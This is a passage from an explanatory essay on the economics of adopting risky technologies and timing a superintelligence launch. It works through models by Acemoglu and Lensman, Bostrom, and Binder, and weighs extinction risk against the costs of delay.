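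Some harms short of extinction may also be impossible to undo. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) considered a technology that could spread to every part of the economy and then turn out to be harmful. In one of their examples, schools let pupils use chatbots, everyone comes to depend on them, and the schools then find that the pupils learn less.

In their model, nobody knows at first whether the technology is harmful. Let *μ* be the chance that it is. If it is harmful, the harm appears at a rate *λ* a year, and each industry already using the technology has a chance *η* of being unable to give it up. As years pass without any sign of harm, *μ* falls.

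Acemoglu and Lensman's rule can be written as follows. An industry should adopt the technology when

this year's gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *H*,

where *H* is the total loss to an industry that is stuck with a harmful technology. Suppose that every industry would gain 1 unit a year, *μ* starts at 20 percent, *λ* is 10 percent and *η* is 50 percent. An industry with an *H* of 50 should adopt at once, because its expected loss is only 0.5. One with an *H* of 200 should wait about 8 years, until *μ* has fallen to 10 percent, and one with an *H* of 1,000 should wait about 25 years. (These figures keep the gain and *H* constant for simplicity. In the full model both change as the technology improves.)

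The best path is therefore to start slowly with the least dangerous uses, and under fairly weak conditions adoption speeds up once people are nearly sure that the technology is harmless. This caution comes from the chance that an industry will be unable to return to the old technology, not from a dislike of risk, since Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that society cares only about the average result. If every industry could go back at any time, *η* would be zero, and they should all adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one.

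Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. They assumed that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster improvement makes getting stuck with it worse. Faster improvement also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses only a small part of the total. The result depends on the damage being large and growing with the technology, so it would not hold for an invention that got safer as it got better.

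In this model, companies adopt new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation that harms a democracy. A tax set separately for each industry could correct this. If officials cannot set such taxes, they can forbid the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen.

The economist Joshua Gans reached a different conclusion with another model, in which making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. That may well be right for chatbots in schools, but liability cannot work for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue.

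### When waiting teaches nothing

Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that people learn about a technology's danger at the same speed however many industries use it. In effect, people could find out whether the technology was dangerous without ever using it. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption partly for simplicity, and defended it by saying that people can often recognise possible misuses before a technology is widespread.

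If a danger shows up only in use, people learn nothing about it by banning all use, a problem that arises in the dispute over geoengineering experiments. They would learn more from a small trial that they could stop.

Society also learns little by waiting if the harm is slow to appear. If *λ* is 1 percent a year, ten years without visible harm lower a 20 percent estimate that an invention is dangerous only to about 18 percent. The damage from CFCs, for example, went unnoticed for more than forty years.

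If a technology could kill everyone at its first use, the years without a disaster before its launch are no evidence that the launch will be safe. A delay helps only if researchers use it to test the technology or make it safer. If they can do neither, waiting a few years is pointless, and the only sensible choices are to launch it now or never.

### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

Bostrom has written about both sides of this trade-off, 23 years apart. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live around the stars in our part of the universe. Even on his most cautious assumptions, each second we delay settling the region loses the chance of more than 10 trillion lives, which seems to be an overwhelming argument for speed.

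He drew the opposite conclusion because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of the time available, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by one in a billion, several million times less than the 0.75 percentage points needed when only living people count.

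But a delay of 10 million years is worthwhile only if humanity can survive the wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of launching an AI against the other dangers in the meantime. If war, plague and everything else carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, a year's delay must cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is a million times Bostrom's figure, even though future people still count fully. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and thought people who cared only about their own survival should accept higher risks.

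Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves future generations out and asks what would be best for people now alive. He supposed that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then gives them more years on average than never launching it, provided that

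(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any chance of extinction *p* below 97 percent. If people would live for only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit is 33 percent.

Averaging in this way makes a 97 percent chance that everyone dies equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. The same calculation would justify killing 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Many people who would take a dangerous medicine themselves would object to that.

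The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also worked out how long to wait. Let *m* be the yearly death rate before the launch, *n* the rate after it, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If people launch after *t* years, they can expect to live for

(1 − *e*⁻ᵐᵗ) / *m* + *e*⁻ᵐᵗ × (1 − *p* × *e*⁻ʳᵗ) / *n*

more years. The first part is the time they live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best wait is

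*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)],

or no wait at all if this is negative. If the risk is 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the formula gives 8 months.

That answer depends heavily on a simplification. Bostrom chose a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year because it gives a life expectancy of 40 years. But only about 0.75 percent of people actually die each year, since most people are young and will die much later. His model therefore makes the first years of a wait look more than three times as deadly as they are. Safety work in this example removes 2 percentage points of risk in its first year, which only just matches the deaths in his model but far exceeds the real ones. With a death rate of 0.75 percent, the best wait grows from 8 months to about 11 years. (The true figure would be a little shorter, because the people now alive will die faster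 as they age.)

The best wait also depends on judgements about value. The table shows it for four versions of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, all using the higher death rate.

| How years of life count | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 1% a year | 80% risk, falling by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 8 months | No wait | 14 years |
| Each later year counts 3% less | 2.6 years | 29 years | 16 years |
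| The same, and life is twice as good after the launch | No wait | No wait | 11 years |
| The same, but extra years add less to a long life | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 12.5 years |

Launching early makes sense when safety work is very fast, because it is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest waits come when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

In a fuller version of the model, Bostrom assumed that safety work goes fastest just after developers have built the system, because they can then study it directly. The risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then at 25 percent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to hurry until the system exists and then wait some months or a few years before using it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Anthropic's 14-day wait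 comes at about the right point for this plan but is much shorter. The advice to hurry depends on the assumed burst of safety work, which nobody has yet been able to observe.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". But Bostrom warns that his models do not by themselves support any policy, and that a badly run pause could do harm, for example by coming so early that people refuse a later and more useful one. On LessWrong, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration anyway. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, but that it may be one part of a more complicated one.

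The two papers are more consistent than they look. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that anyone who counts only existing people must balance the danger of extinction against the danger that those people will die of old age first. The 2026 paper calculates that balance. He has not yet published the matching calculation for people who count future generations too.

### What nobody can measure

The most important number in the timing models is how much a year's delay would reduce the danger, and nobody can measure it. Nobody has ever launched a superintelligence, so researchers have no failures to count and cannot check whether a year of safety work removed a tenth of the risk or none of it. The size of the risk today is just as uncertain, and so is the claim that superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years.

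Some inputs to these models are less certain than they look. Economists estimate the value of a year of life partly from what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves, which may be a poor guide to how much to pay to avoid human extinction. They can also estimate *γ* from how people save and insure, but they cannot observe how anyone behaves with infinite wealth.

Other inputs are moral choices that measurement can't settle, such as how much a future person counts or whether a tenth year of extra life matters as much as the first.

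The models therefore mostly change what people disagree about. Suppose two people both put the risk at 20 percent, count only the living and believe that superintelligence would end all deaths. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it removes more than about 3 percent of the risk, or 0.6 percentage points. They no longer need to argue about whether progress is good, but they may still disagree about whether safety researchers can achieve that much in a year. This is a better question because evidence could at least help answer it. But if one of them also counts future generations, they will disagree about how much risk the delay must remove to be worthwhile, and evidence will not help resolve that disagreement.

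Even a good answer would be hard to apply to the modest steps companies have taken. Gould and Bostock expected Anthropic's 14-day wait to cause a 37-day delay. By the break-even calculation, that delay benefits people now alive if it cuts the chance of extinction by at least about 0.08 percentage points, or one in 1,300, which is too small a change for any test or forecast to detect.
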